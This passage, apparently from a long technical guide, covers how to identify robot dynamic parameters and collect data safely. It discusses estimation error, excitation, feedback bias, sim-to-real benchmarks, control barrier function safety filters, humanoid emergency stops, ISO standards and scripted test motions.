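Halving the frequency quarters the acceleration, so the error in I becomes four times larger, while halving the amplitude doubles that error. The error in b depends only on speed and doubles in both cases. More data can reduce these errors, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of samples. At 100 samples per second, the original recording lasts ten seconds. Matching its precision for I would take 40 seconds at half the amplitude or 160 seconds at half the frequency.

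The smaller, faster swing in the last row avoids any loss in I because it keeps the same acceleration. It needs the same peak inertial torque as the original motion, so it does not suit a robot whose torque is also limited. Engineers also cannot raise the frequency indefinitely. Leboutet and colleagues say an industrial robot's rigid-body motion is typically below 10 Hz, and above that, flexing and vibration may dominate the recording.

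Whether an error of 0.0076 is acceptable depends on how the estimate will be used. The braking controller that became unstable on a light joint needed an inertia above 0.05 kg·m² to remain stable. If the true value is 0.06, the first motion gives an estimate within about 0.004 of it in 95% of cases, which is close enough to rule out instability. At half the frequency, the margin is 0.015, which is too wide to tell whether the controller would be stable.

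Many papers judge a motion by the condition number of W, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value. A high number means that the data determine some combination of parameters far worse than another. *Momentum Model-based Minimal Parameter Identification of a Space Robot* (2018) reports a value of about 10¹⁸ for a motion that excited only some of the parameters, and 248.8 after optimizing the motion. The condition number works well as a warning of this problem, but it does not measure precision. For the single joint, halving the frequency of the first motion in the table lowers it from 6.3 to 3.1, even though both errors grow. It also changes with the units of the parameters.

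Tests on a real arm gave a similar result. Oaki, Yamane and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Dynamic Parameter Identification for a Low-Cost Robot Arm*, fitted a model to each of 40 hand-designed motions and used it to predict the torques in three others. The condition numbers ranged from 32 to 172 and showed no reliable relation to the prediction error. The motion with the worst condition number gave the best predictions. Oaki and colleagues therefore use the number to reject bad recordings but not to choose among acceptable ones.

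Their arm also shows why calculated standard errors tend to be too small. The formula assumes independent noise, but the rigid-body model left a residual of 27% of the torque, and that residual had structure, probably from the coarse joint encoders. Sampling faster would add many nearly identical errors and little information. The torque values came from multiplying motor current by a catalogue constant and an empirical factor of 1.3 that nobody had checked against a torque sensor on this arm. If this factor were 10% too high, every estimated inertia and friction coefficient would be too, and no motion would reveal the error.

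### Parameters that appear only in combination

Some parameters cannot be identified from any motion of the robot. If the single joint carries a small weight of mass m at distance r from its vertical axis, the torque depends on m and r only through m·r². A weight of 1 kg at 0.2 m and one of 4 kg at 0.1 m both contribute 0.04 kg·m², so they cannot be distinguished by moving this joint. If the axis is horizontal, gravity adds a torque proportional to m·r, which is 0.2 kg·m for the first weight and 0.4 kg·m for the second. The torque needed to hold the joint still at an angle from vertical is then enough to distinguish them.

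Leboutet and colleagues distinguish this structural problem from poor excitation, which a better motion can fix. Solving the structural problem requires estimating a smaller set of unknowns, the base parameters, which are the combinations that affect the joint torques. For one surgical robot arm, *Dynamic Model Identification and Gravity Compensation for the dVRK-Si Patient Side Manipulator* (2026) reduces 174 parameters to 48. Simulators usually still need a separate mass for each link. Any physically possible values that produce the right combinations will give the same joint torques, so it is a mistake to treat an individual mass in a fitted simulator as a measurement.

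Other combinations can be separated in principle, but some motions make this hard. Real joints also have Coulomb friction, which resists motion with the same torque at any speed. At one constant speed, it can't be distinguished from viscous friction. In the sine motion the two effects are still 90% correlated, and adding a Coulomb term to the model raises the standard error of b from 0.012 to 0.027. Sweeps at several speeds separate the terms much better.

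Adding a parameter can therefore make a model's predictions worse. Oaki and colleagues considered 18 products of inertia, which describe how unevenly the mass of a link lies around its axes. These accounted for only 1.7% of the torque on their arm. Including them made the predictions for new motions worse on all seven recordings the team compared, by up to 5.9%, so the team left them out.

Control theory calls sufficiently varied motion persistent excitation. An input is persistently exciting of order n if its last n values never settle into a fixed linear relation. A constant input has order 1, a sine wave has order 2, and each additional frequency adds 2. A model with more unknowns needs an input of higher order, but a rich input is not sufficient on its own. *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (2026) proves that, for linear systems, the starting state and the input must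 together make the recorded motion cover every direction of the state space. For example, shaking an arm's base joint in every possible way reveals nothing about friction in an elbow that stays locked.

### Why feedback complicates the estimate

If engineers send torque signals to most robots without position feedback, the joints drift, and a walking robot falls. Leboutet and colleagues conclude that robots have to be under feedback control during identification. The controller computes its commands from the measured motion, which affects the data in two ways.

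The braking controller, which applies τ = −k·q̇, is a simple example. If nothing disturbs the joint, its speed decays exponentially, so the acceleration is always the same multiple of the speed: q̈ = −c·q̇. Substituting both into the joint's equation leaves only

b = c·I − k

With k = 1 and a measured decay rate of c = 11 per second, an inertia of 0.1 with friction of 0.1 and an inertia of 0.2 with friction of 1.2 both fit the recording perfectly. This happens because the columns of W are proportional, and repeating the run does not change that.

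If random pushes disturb the joint, speed and acceleration vary separately, but least squares still gives the wrong parameters. The controller still applies the torque −k·q̇ at every speed, so least squares finds a perfect fit at I = 0 and b = −k, which describes a joint without inertia whose friction pushes it along. This estimate describes the controller instead of the robot. Least squares is unbiased only if W and the errors are uncorrelated. Here the pushes are errors in the torque equation, and the controller's response makes its commands correlate with them.

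Most recordings lie between these extremes because the robot also follows a reference, the path that engineers want it to take. In *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, a lecture course at Linköping University, Enqvist shows that the bias is small at frequencies where the controller's reaction to disturbances makes up little of the command. The bias also vanishes with enough data if the reference varies sufficiently and the model describes both the system and its noise correctly.

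A model fitted to data recorded under a feedback controller can predict that controller's behaviour accurately and still be wrong about the effect of commands. Wu (2026), in *Control-Channel Informativity for Koopman EDMDc under Behavior-Policy Data*, simulated a system in which the next state is 0.85 times the current state plus 0.6 times the command, with a little noise. Under the feedback rule u = −0.7x, the state shrinks to 0.43 times its value at each step. A model in which the state shrinks at this rate and commands have no effect predicts this equally well. With 800 samples, the fitted model's error on the controller's own behaviour was 0.0199, as small as the noise allows, but its error for freely chosen commands was 1.08. Wu then added a small random signal (dither) with a standard deviation of 0.03 to the commands, which reduced the error for freely chosen commands to 0.029 and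 left the error on the controller's own behaviour unchanged.

The Fisher information about the command's effect is N·s²/σ² in this example, where N is the number of samples, s the size of the dither and σ the noise, so halving the dither means collecting four times as many samples for the same information. Wu's test for existing recordings follows from the same idea and involves predicting the commands from the states, then measuring the remaining variation. If almost none remains, more data from the same controller won't help.

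A trained policy is a feedback rule of this kind, because it computes its commands from its observations. Exploration noise acts as dither, but adding it to an untested policy is dangerous. A tested controller following a planned reference can provide variation that engineers know in advance.

Identification can therefore still work under feedback. In a survey, Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström argue that feedback does not necessarily reduce accuracy and that the best input may require it. According to *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025), a linear system can be identifiable without any added signal if the controller is sufficiently complex or delayed, and a sufficiently rich added signal makes it identifiable with any controller the paper considers.

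The fitting method can also reduce the bias. Leboutet and colleagues describe the instrumental variables method, which simulates the robot with the same controller and uses the noise-free simulated motion to help solve the equations. SimOpt compares simulated motions with real ones, so it also avoids regressing torques on noisy accelerations. Neither method can recover information that is missing from the recorded motion.

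### What a failing policy records

An arm that is supposed to push a block but passes above it collects no data about the block's mass or friction. Changing either one in the simulator does not change the predicted recording, so the Fisher information about them is exactly zero. The run may still provide good data about the arm's own joints. Tiboni, Arndt and colleagues (2022), in *Online vs. Offline Adaptive Domain Randomization Benchmark*, give this example to show how an intermediate policy can stall the whole loop, because the next fit has no data to correct the error that made the arm miss.

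If a walking robot falls after 20 of a planned 200 steps, the standard errors are about three times larger than for the full run, assuming that all steps are equally informative. In practice the loss is often worse, because the robot never reaches the later phases of its gait and the data contain no information about parameters that matter only in those phases. The fall also makes simulated and real runs hard to compare. A tiny difference in friction can determine whether the simulated robot falls forward or backward, and the distance between the two runs then depends mostly on the direction of the fall.

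A failing policy can still record useful data. SimOpt's peg missed the hole on its first attempts, but the recordings were good enough to correct the simulator. Violent vibration reveals a joint's inertia very well because the accelerations are so large, but the sine motion determines the same inertia to within a few per cent without hammering the gears. The problem with a failing policy is that nobody chose which motions it would record.

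### The 2022 benchmark

Tiboni and colleagues compared two online methods, SimOpt and BayRn, with two offline ones, DROID and DROPO. DROID replays the recorded commands in simulation and adjusts the parameters until the motions match, while DROPO searches for the parameter distribution that makes the recorded transitions most probable. They tested the methods on four standard simulated robots: Hopper (4 unknown parameters), HalfCheetah (8), Walker2D (13) and Humanoid (30). A second simulator with different parameters stood in for the real robot. They repeated the comparison with noisy measurements, and again with some parameters excluded from the fit and fixed at 20% below their true values.

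The online methods had up to five rounds, each with one trajectory of at most 200 steps, or about ten seconds of motion in total. To test how much the policy used to collect data matters, Tiboni and colleagues also ran a version of SimOpt that collected all its data with the first policy, trained on the initial guess. This version failed on Walker2D, but ordinary SimOpt succeeded. With exact measurements and no excluded parameters, ordinary SimOpt solved all four tasks within the five rounds.

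Under more realistic conditions on Humanoid, SimOpt did worse with noisy measurements and struggled when the model had wrong fixed parameters. Tiboni and colleagues attribute the noise result to weak intermediate policies, which failed in the target simulator and hindered the next fit. They believe the same explanation applies to the wrong fixed parameters, but did not test this separately. They call dependence on the current policy the main limitation of online methods.

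DROPO had the highest average return, and with exact or noisy measurements it solved every task from a single trajectory. Both that trajectory and the data with which the restricted SimOpt failed on Walker2D came from policies trained on the initial guess. A poor policy's recordings therefore contained enough information for DROPO but not for the restricted SimOpt. DROPO repeatedly resets the simulator to the recorded state, so a fall does not affect the comparison of earlier steps. The benchmark is better evidence that SimOpt depends on a good policy to collect its data than that poor policies always produce useless data.

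DROPO's advantage depends on knowing the robot's complete state, and the method needed more tuning and computing time than the others. DROID's replayed motions tended to drift from the recorded ones, and on Walker2D adding more trajectories sometimes made its results worse. BayRn did poorly with eight or more parameters, and the researchers did not report its results on Humanoid, but it was the best method on Hopper with wrong fixed parameters.

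The comparison leaves out much that matters for collecting data on a real robot. It used no hardware, and falls had no consequences, so the results don't measure harm. Each result is an average over only three random seeds. In the main tests, the offline methods used trajectories that SimOpt's policies had gathered. This makes the comparison of fitting methods fair, but it doesn't show that the offline methods would do as well with safer data.

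In a smaller test, Tiboni and colleagues compared data sources on Hopper and Walker2D with noisy measurements. They gave the offline methods SimOpt's data, data from random commands, or data from a policy trained on the initial guess. On Hopper, the source made little difference once there were enough transitions. On Walker2D, it affected DROID considerably more than DROPO. Random commands are not a safe choice for a real walking robot. The researchers could not include human demonstrations because the test was purely simulated. They also expect manipulation to be more demanding than locomotion, because the robot must at least touch the objects.

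No later study seems to have compared these methods directly. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, offline fitting converges to the right answer as the data set grows. This supports the approach in general, but an engineer still has to calculate the information in a particular planned motion to know whether ten seconds of it are enough.

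## Setting and enforcing safety limits before collecting data

A motion that reveals a lot about a robot's parameters can still drive a joint into its end stop or swing an arm into someone. So before the first recording, engineers list the hazards, turn each one into a limit on something the robot can measure, add a margin, choose a device to enforce the limit, and test that it stops the robot. These steps overlap a little because the margin depends on how quickly the device reacts.

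### From hazards to limits

The hazard list should cover normal operation and also faults, such as a frozen sensor, a lost network connection or a cable that catches on the arm. Each hazard needs a measurable quantity and a numerical limit, because a controller can't check an instruction like "avoid violent motion".

| Hazard | Quantity to limit | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|
| A joint hits its end stop | Joint position | Mechanical range minus stopping distance |
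| A limb strikes something hard | Joint speed | Stopping distance and energy of the blow |
| Gears or links break | Motor torque | Rating of the weakest part |
| A motor overheats | Motor temperature | Maker's maximum minus the rise expected during a stop |
| The robot crushes an object or its own gripper | Contact force | Strength of the weaker of the two |
| Two links of the robot collide | Distance between them | Errors in joint angles and geometry |
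| An arm leaves the cleared area | Position of hand, elbow and tool | Edge of the area minus stopping distance |
| The robot falls | Body tilt and trunk height | Largest tilt from which the fallback controller recovers in tests |

Some of these quantities must be calculated from others. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, detect self-collision by approximating a humanoid's links with spheres and capsules. They subtract the radii of two shapes from the distance between their centres or centre lines, and a negative result means a collision.

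*Winning a Won Game* (2026) combines three limits for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that has to jump a 25 cm gap: the trunk's height above the ground, the body's tilt, and the contact force on any part other than the feet. The method scales the robot's margin to each limit and uses the smallest, so one number measures how close the robot is to its nearest limit. In simulation, a controller that only avoided danger rarely completed the jump. Another controller often reached the far side, but it did not have to stay safe afterwards, so the robot was vulnerable during landing. For a dynamic motion, the limits therefore have to hold until the robot has come to rest, even if the useful part of the recording ends earlier.

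Temperature needs different treatment because a hot motor takes minutes to cool. Engineers can set one temperature that ends the run and a lower one below which the next run may begin. This rule might have prevented some of the motor overheating in *ASAP*. It also makes the recordings more consistent, since gearbox friction usually changes as the grease warms up.

### The stopping distance

Suppose a joint is turning at ω = 2 rad/s when the controller detects a problem. For a delay of t = 0.02 s the joint keeps turning at the same speed. The motor then brakes with a constant torque of τ = 2 N·m. The joint, which has inertia I, comes to rest after

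s = ω·t + I·ω²/(2τ)

With an inertia of 0.10 kg·m², the joint needs 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14 rad, or about 8 degrees, to stop. If the inertia may be as high as 0.15 kg·m², the joint may need 0.04 + 0.15 = 0.19 rad. If an engineer assumes the lower value and allows only 0.14 rad, a joint with the higher inertia could hit its end stop at about 1.2 rad/s, more than half its original speed.

The position limit thus depends on a parameter that the experiment is meant to identify. Engineers can instead set the limit using that parameter's worst plausible value, taken from a range based on design drawings, weighed parts and possible payloads. In this example, they would leave 0.19 rad free, or cap the speed at 1.7 rad/s if the joint has only 0.14 rad to spare.

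The braking torque is also an estimate, and may rest on an unchecked conversion factor like the one for Oaki and colleagues' arm. If the motor brakes with only 1.8 N·m, the heavier joint needs 0.21 rad to stop. If it brakes with the full 2 N·m but gravity pulls the link onward with 0.5 N·m, the joint needs 0.24 rad.

The worst value can lie at either end of the range. A high inertia lengthens the stopping distance, but a low inertia made the braking controller in the earlier example unstable. Engineers therefore have to check each limit across the whole range.

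A motion known in advance needs much less room to stop. When a joint follows the sine motion of 0.3 rad at 1 Hz, it moves fastest at the centre and slowly near the turning points. Even with an inertia of 0.15, the joint travels only about 0.012 rad past the planned turning point if an emergency stop comes at the worst moment. A policy that may reach 2 rad/s at any position always needs 0.19 rad of free travel.

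### Choosing what enforces each limit

An operator who takes one second to press a button can't protect this joint, because it would travel 2 rad in that time. Motor controllers react far faster, and their torque and position limits can still work if the main computer crashes. Self-collision and workspace limits involve several joints at once, so a program with access to the whole robot's posture usually has to enforce them.

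Engineers can do most of the checking for a scripted motion beforehand. They simulate the motion with parameters from across the plausible range and reject it if any simulation breaks a limit. Nobody knows the commands from a learned policy or a human operator in advance, so a safety filter has to check each one just before the robot executes it.

### Control barrier functions

Many safety filters use a control barrier function h(x), which is positive while the state x is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For an upper joint limit, h can simply be the remaining distance, q_max − q. The filter permits a command u only if

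ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes under the command. The function α, often a constant times h, increases with h and equals zero at h = 0. The remaining distance can therefore shrink quickly while it is large, but only more and more slowly as the joint nears the limit, and not at all once it gets there. If the model is right and every command satisfies the condition, a robot that starts in a safe state stays safe.

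If the requested command u_des fails the condition, the filter replaces it with the closest command that passes:

minimize over u:  ‖u − u_des‖²  subject to  ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), this is a quadratic program if the model is continuous-time and its equations are linear in the command. Computers can solve small quadratic programs very quickly, and Lee and colleagues solve theirs 2,000 times per second.

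A filter that adjusts joint speeds using α(h) = 5h permits at most 1 rad/s at 0.2 rad from the limit, so a request for 0.8 rad/s passes unchanged and a request for 2 rad/s is reduced to 1 rad/s. A joint moving at 2 rad/s begins to slow down 0.4 rad before the limit, but only 0.17 rad before it if the constant is 12 instead of 5. That shorter distance is enough to stop a joint with an inertia of 0.10, but not one with an inertia of 0.15. The speed condition doesn't include inertia, so an engineer who looks only at the filter's equations would miss the problem.

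### Filters for uncertain parameters

A robust filter requires the condition to hold for every parameter value θ in a set Θ:

min over θ ∈ Θ of  ḣ(x, u, θ)  ≥  −α(h(x, θ)) for each θ

When the commands are torques, h must also account for speed. A natural choice for h is the remaining distance minus the stopping distance, which depends on the inertia. If Θ runs from 0.10 to 0.15, the filter must leave room for the stopping distance at 0.15. *Robust Adaptive Time-Varying Control Barrier Function with Application to Robotic Surface Treatment* (2025) applies this idea to a safe region that depends on the unknown parameters, and tightens the region to allow for errors in the parameter estimates.

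A wide set of possible parameter values can make the robot very cautious. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) simulates a car following another under unknown resistance. The average clearance was 6.27 m with a worst-case margin and 0.53 m with a filter that updated its estimate of the resistance while driving. During identification, similar caution could keep the robot from making the motions that would reveal its parameters. Engineers can start with the wide set and a gentle motion, then narrow the set after the first fit and allow a larger motion.

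Lee and colleagues don't list the uncertain parameters individually. They treat the combined effect of modelling and tracking errors as a bounded disturbance and tighten the condition to

ḣ ≥ −α·h + ‖∇h‖²/ε

where ∇h is the gradient of h and a smaller ε gives a larger margin. For a joint limit with α = 5 and ε = 10, the permitted speed toward the limit reaches zero at 0.02 rad from it.

### Predictive filters and fallback manoeuvres

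A barrier filter checks one step at a time, which is a weakness when a safe stop takes many steps. Predictive filters check further ahead. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) requires a workable fallback at every step.

1. The policy proposes a command.
2. The filter predicts the state that would follow and searches for a sequence of commands that would take the robot from there to a known safe state without breaking a limit. For an arm, the safe state could be standing still with the brakes on.
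3. If the search succeeds, the robot executes the proposed command and the filter stores the sequence as the new fallback.
4. If the search fails, the robot follows the fallback stored at the previous step.

The robot must have a fallback before the policy takes over, and must keep it until a new one is ready. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) extends this approach to nonlinear models learned from data. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, predictive filters can adjust an unsafe command slightly instead of rejecting it, but they must solve a planning problem over the whole horizon, while a barrier filter only has to satisfy a single one-step constraint.

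Model predictive shielding avoids this search by simulating one fixed fallback controller from the next state and switching to it if the simulation breaks a limit. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) identifies a weakness in such methods: they evaluate the policy only through the fallback manoeuvre. A clumsy fallback can therefore make the filter interrupt motions that would have been safe. For example, the policy has more freedom on an arm that can brake hard than on one that can only coast to a stop.

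### A barrier filter on a humanoid

Lee and colleagues tested their filter on TOCABI, a humanoid about 1.8 m tall with 33 degrees of freedom. The robot's mass was 96 kg in the controller's model but 102 kg on a scale, so the test included a real modelling error of about 6%.

TOCABI shifted its weight onto its left foot while its hands moved along planned paths, one of which called for the left hand to move 60 cm both sideways and upward. It then lifted its right foot 15 cm for ten seconds. The researchers limited the distance between each hand and its shoulder to 62 cm, because commanding a hand to an unreachable point could produce excessive joint speeds. The hands followed their paths accurately until they neared this limit. The filter then changed the commands, and both distances stayed below 62 cm throughout.

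TOCABI also kept its balance, but this depended on the part of the controller that planned the forces at the feet. The robot fell when the researchers removed that part's contribution to the torque commands and kept only position feedback in the joints, so a filter for arm limits evidently can't replace a balance controller.

The team compared filters in simulations where every link was 20% heavier than the controller's model assumed and the hands followed circles that passed through the torso. A plain barrier filter failed to prevent about half of the collisions at every α they tried from 1 to 50. The filter with the extra margin prevented all of them with ε = 10 and α up to 30, but with α at 35 or more, the commands became jerky near the limits and collisions returned. Engineers would have to find suitable settings in simulation before relying on such a filter. A 6% mass error on one robot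 is also a mild test of how the filter would perform on hardware whose parameters nobody has identified yet.

### Where filters fail

Tests on another real robot suggest that a filter without a margin can be almost useless. In *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025) sent a Go2 at 1 m/s along a slippery, sideways-slanting ramp 3 m long and 1 m wide. The filter had to keep the robot within half a metre of the centre line. Without a filter, the robot consistently drifted out of bounds, and a filter that assumed no disturbance did no better. The researchers then recorded 5,000 steps on the course to measure the disturbance and used these measurements to set a margin. With this margin, the robot stayed within bounds in four of five runs.

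The result supports margins based on data, but five runs are too few to estimate a failure rate. Setting the margin also required recordings from the same slippery ramp, so someone had to protect the robot by other means while making them.

Predictive filters also depend on their models. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* that even minor deviations from the model assumptions can make such a filter fail.

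Late or inaccurate measurements have a similar effect, because the filter checks the measured state, not the true one. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, propose barrier conditions with an extra term that accounts for this error without requiring its size to be known in advance. A constant term can make a robot overcautious, so Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, adjust the term while a tracked robot drives. The robot locates itself with cameras and motion sensors, and its position estimate becomes less certain between global position updates.

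The filter's computing time also adds to the delay. One method that Mestres and colleagues simulated took 80 milliseconds per command, compared with less than 4 for the others. At 2 rad/s, a joint moves 0.16 rad in that time, more than its stopping distance in the lighter case.

Sometimes no command satisfies every limit. For example, an arm may have to move left to avoid an approaching object and right to avoid the robot's own head. Lee and colleagues did not encounter this problem on TOCABI, whose upper body has many extra joints. They suggest relaxing the limits slightly on simpler robots, but doing so generally gives up the safety guarantee. Larger margins make the problem more common. In Mestres and colleagues' simulations, one method ran out of permitted commands when the random sideways push had a standard deviation of 3 cm per step, while another continued to 21 cm. Engineers should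 decide in advance what the robot does when the filter finds no solution, such as starting a tested fallback controller. Wabersich and Zeilinger instead add a second optimization that always has a solution and steers the system back toward the states where the original filter works.

A high probability of safety at each step can still give a weak guarantee over a whole run. If each step keeps the robot safe with probability 1 − δ, Mestres and colleagues' result guarantees that it stays safe for H steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^H. With δ = 0.1 and 20 steps, this bound is only 12%, though far fewer than 88% of their simulated runs failed. A 95% guarantee over 200 steps would require a δ of about 1 in 3,900.

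### Robots that fall when the power goes off

The simple fallback for most industrial machines is to cut the power immediately, which safety engineers call a Category 0 stop. In a Category 1 stop, the machine comes to rest under control before losing power. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* that a walking humanoid has no safe Category 0 stop.

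Their work cell at Siemens therefore keeps the robot powered during a stop. A Unitree G1 moves small cubes between two stations in a 3 by 1.5 m area. If someone breaks a light curtain or presses the emergency stop, a safety controller sends a stop command over a wireless link, and the robot has to reach a balanced standstill. It should also stand still if the link fails. It may move again only after the cause is gone and an operator has confirmed the reset.

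The robot itself is the weak point of the emergency stop. In a Siemens reference design with similar sensors and safety controllers, the components that detect the emergency stop and decide on a response have a combined probability of dangerous failure of about 6 in a billion per hour. Ding and colleagues don't claim that the complete stop meets a certified safety level, because they have no corresponding figure for the G1's balancing policy and the robot's onboard computer is not safety-rated.

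For data collection, the fallback controller should already have worked on the same robot, as the manufacturer's standing or walking controller has. It can't be the policy under test, because that policy may be the reason for the stop. The timing of the switch also matters, since a robot in mid-step can't freeze on one foot. Ding and colleagues mention a method in which a neural network predicts whether the robot can still stop safely and intervenes while it can. The prediction is only a probability, so the robot still needs something to catch it if it falls.

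### Hoists, padding, fences and emergency stops

A hoist should catch the robot before it gains much speed. If a 32 kg humanoid drops 20 cm before its rope tightens, and the rope then stretches by 5 cm, the average force on the rope and harness is five times the robot's weight, or about 1,600 newtons. Less slack or a more elastic rope reduces the load. The rope must still be slack during useful recordings, because any tension supports part of the robot's weight and distorts the estimates of mass and ground friction. With a force sensor in the rope, engineers can identify and exclude samples recorded under tension.

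A policy can still be dangerous while the robot is hanging, as the accidents with DeREK and the H1 in its test frame suggest. The operator should therefore stop the policy before lifting the robot, and nobody should reach in to steady it while its motors are active.

Padding reduces damage from a fall but also changes the robot. One kilogram of foam adds about 3% to the mass of a G1, so the padding should be in the model or stay on when the finished policy runs. Soft mats work best around the test area rather than under the robot's feet, where they would change the stiffness and friction of the ground.

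A fence or light curtain has to be far enough from the robot that the robot can stop before a person reaches it. ISO 13855 relates this distance to the person's approach speed and the machine's stopping time. If a humanoid takes one second to reach a balanced standstill, someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.6 m in that time, which is more than the depth of Ding and colleagues' cell.

An emergency stop should not be the main protection, because a person has to notice the danger and press it. Following the machinery standards, Ding and colleagues treat the button as a supplement to the light curtain and the cell's layout. They also use a laser scanner on the robot to stop it near obstacles, but don't count the scanner as a safety function because nobody has established how reliable it is.

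### What the standards require near people

ISO (2025) published ISO 10218-1, the first part of its revised safety standard for industrial robots, in February 2025. This part covers the robot itself. According to The Robot Report, the second part covers the robot's installation, including safeguards around the work cell, and emphasizes risk assessment. ANSI, the American standards institute, lists clearer functional safety requirements and cybersecurity among the main changes to the first part. The revision also divides robots into two classes, and IBF Solutions, a machinery safety company, expects the vast majority to belong to Class II, which has stricter requirements than the class for very weak robots.

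The second part now contains the rules for people who work close to robots, which used to be in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066. IBF Solutions lists three arrangements: a person guides the robot by hand, the robot slows down or stops as someone approaches, or the application limits the robot's power and force so that contact does not injure anyone.

Separation distances and impact forces depend on the robot's dynamics. The joint in the stopping example takes 0.12 s to stop if its inertia is 0.10 and 0.17 s if it is 0.15. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 19 cm in the first case and 27 cm in the second. Until engineers have reliable values for the whole robot, the safest arrangement is to keep everyone outside the fence while the robot moves.

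ISO 10218 gives little guidance on a humanoid's balance. According to the proposal for a new standard, published by the British trade association MTA, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, and the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. In mid-2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, so its requirements may still change. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade group, expected publication around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026).

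The draft covers workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, which could include some laboratories. It does not apply to exoskeletons or to robots whose speed and direction an operator controls entirely, so some teleoperated data collection would fall outside it. In China, six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. They recommend a maximum speed of 0.5 m/s near people, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). None of these documents contains a complete safety plan for running an untested policy on a humanoid in a laboratory, so the team has to assess the risk itself and record why it considers the protection sufficient.

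### Testing the stop

Before the experiment, engineers should test everything that is meant to stop the robot, including the operator's button, each software limit, a disconnected network cable and a frozen sensor reading. They start at low speed and measure how far the robot travels after each trigger. At 1 rad/s, the example joint needs 0.045 rad to stop if its inertia is 0.10 and 0.058 rad if it is 0.15, so engineers can tell which value is closer to the true inertia before anyone runs the joint at 2 rad/s.

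Stops at several speeds also separate the delay from the braking. Dividing the stopping distance by the speed gives

s/ω = t + ω·I/(2τ)

A plot of s/ω against ω should be a straight line that has slope I/(2τ) and meets the vertical axis at the delay t. A point well above the line may mean that the motor has reached its torque limit or that messages sometimes arrive late.

A legged robot needs stop tests in different phases of its step, while attached to a slack hoist. After thirty successful stops in a row, the failure rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. The tests are good at finding wiring errors and wrong settings, but they can't prove that a stop is reliable enough to protect a person.

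### Recording what the robot actually received

When a safety filter changes a command, the fit should use the applied command. Suppose a policy requests 3 N·m, the filter reduces this to 2 N·m, and the joint accelerates at 20 rad/s². Dividing the applied torque by the acceleration gives the correct inertia of 0.10 kg·m², but using the requested torque gives 0.15 kg·m². The log should include both commands, the time of the change, and the limit that caused it. If a motor controller reduces the command further, the log should also include the motor's measured current.

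Even a correct log may lack information that the planned motion would have provided. If a filter caps the speed of the 0.3 rad, 1 Hz sine motion at half its peak, the joint moves at constant speed for two thirds of the time. The standard error of the inertia rises by only 28%. But in a model that includes Coulomb friction, the standard error of the viscous friction rises from 0.027 to 0.059, because a joint that mostly moves at one speed gives little information about how friction changes with speed.

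If a filter intervenes often, it also creates the feedback problem in Wu's example. Near a limit, a barrier filter with α(h) = 5h sets the joint's speed to 5·(q_max − q). Position alone then determines the command, and the filter removes any small random signal that would have pushed the joint faster.

After a short trial run, engineers can count how many commands the filter changed and recalculate the Fisher information from the applied commands and the measured motion. If a parameter has become too uncertain, they should redesign the motion within the limits rather than loosen them. The filter should rarely change a command in a well-planned scripted run, so a changed command is a reason to stop and find the cause.

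## Scripted test motions

A scripted motion is a path for every joint that engineers compute before the recording. The robot follows it with a simple tracking controller, often one that applies the torque

τ = P·(q̂ − q) − D·q̇

Here q̂ is the planned angle, q the measured angle, P the gain that pulls the joint toward q̂, and D the damping gain. No learned policy is used, so this formula alone determines how the joint reacts to anything unexpected.

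### What engineers can check beforehand

Because q̂ is a known function of time, its derivatives give the planned speed and acceleration at every moment. Before switching on a motor, engineers can compare both with the limits and use a geometric model of the robot to check the path for collisions. As *An Energy Balance Based Method for Parameter Identification of a Free-Flying Robot* (2018) notes, computing such a path does not require the robot's inertial parameters. A wrong mass in the simulator therefore does not affect the planned path, though it can make a policy perform badly.

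The torque is less certain. *System Identification under Constraints and Disturbance* (2026) includes torque limits in its motion planning and calculates the torques from the robot's equations of motion. The torque check, like the stopping distance calculation, therefore needs to use the worst plausible parameter values.

The robot also does not follow the plan exactly. For example, a joint with an inertia of 0.15 kg·m² and little friction, under a controller with P = 60 N·m/rad and D = 2 N·m·s/rad, swings 59% further than planned when the plan is a 2.8 Hz sine wave, which is close to the joint's natural frequency. Well above that frequency, it moves less far than planned. *Towards bridging the gap* (Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter, 2025) reports bench tests with the same gains in which a loaded motor moved only about a fifth as far as commanded at 10 Hz. Engineers should therefore simulate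 the joint together with its controller and apply the limits to both the plan and the simulated motion.

Some tracking error is useful when the recording contains only joint angles, because inertia and friction then have to be identified from the difference between the planned and measured angles. Perfect tracking would hide both. Bjelonic and colleagues therefore recommend low gains, which leave more tracking error. With P = 60, a joint with an inertia of 0.10 has a natural frequency of 3.9 Hz, which a test motion can reach. With P = 250, the natural frequency rises to 8 Hz, which may be too fast for the robot's structure.

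Finally, the motion is planned as if nothing were in the way. If the arm presses on a misplaced table, a gap of 0.1 rad between the planned and measured angles produces a torque of 6 N·m at P = 60. Limiting the gap the controller can act on limits the force. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) do this in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* on a UR7e arm, whose controller tracks a planned position and orientation of the gripper.

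### Steps, slow sweeps and chirps

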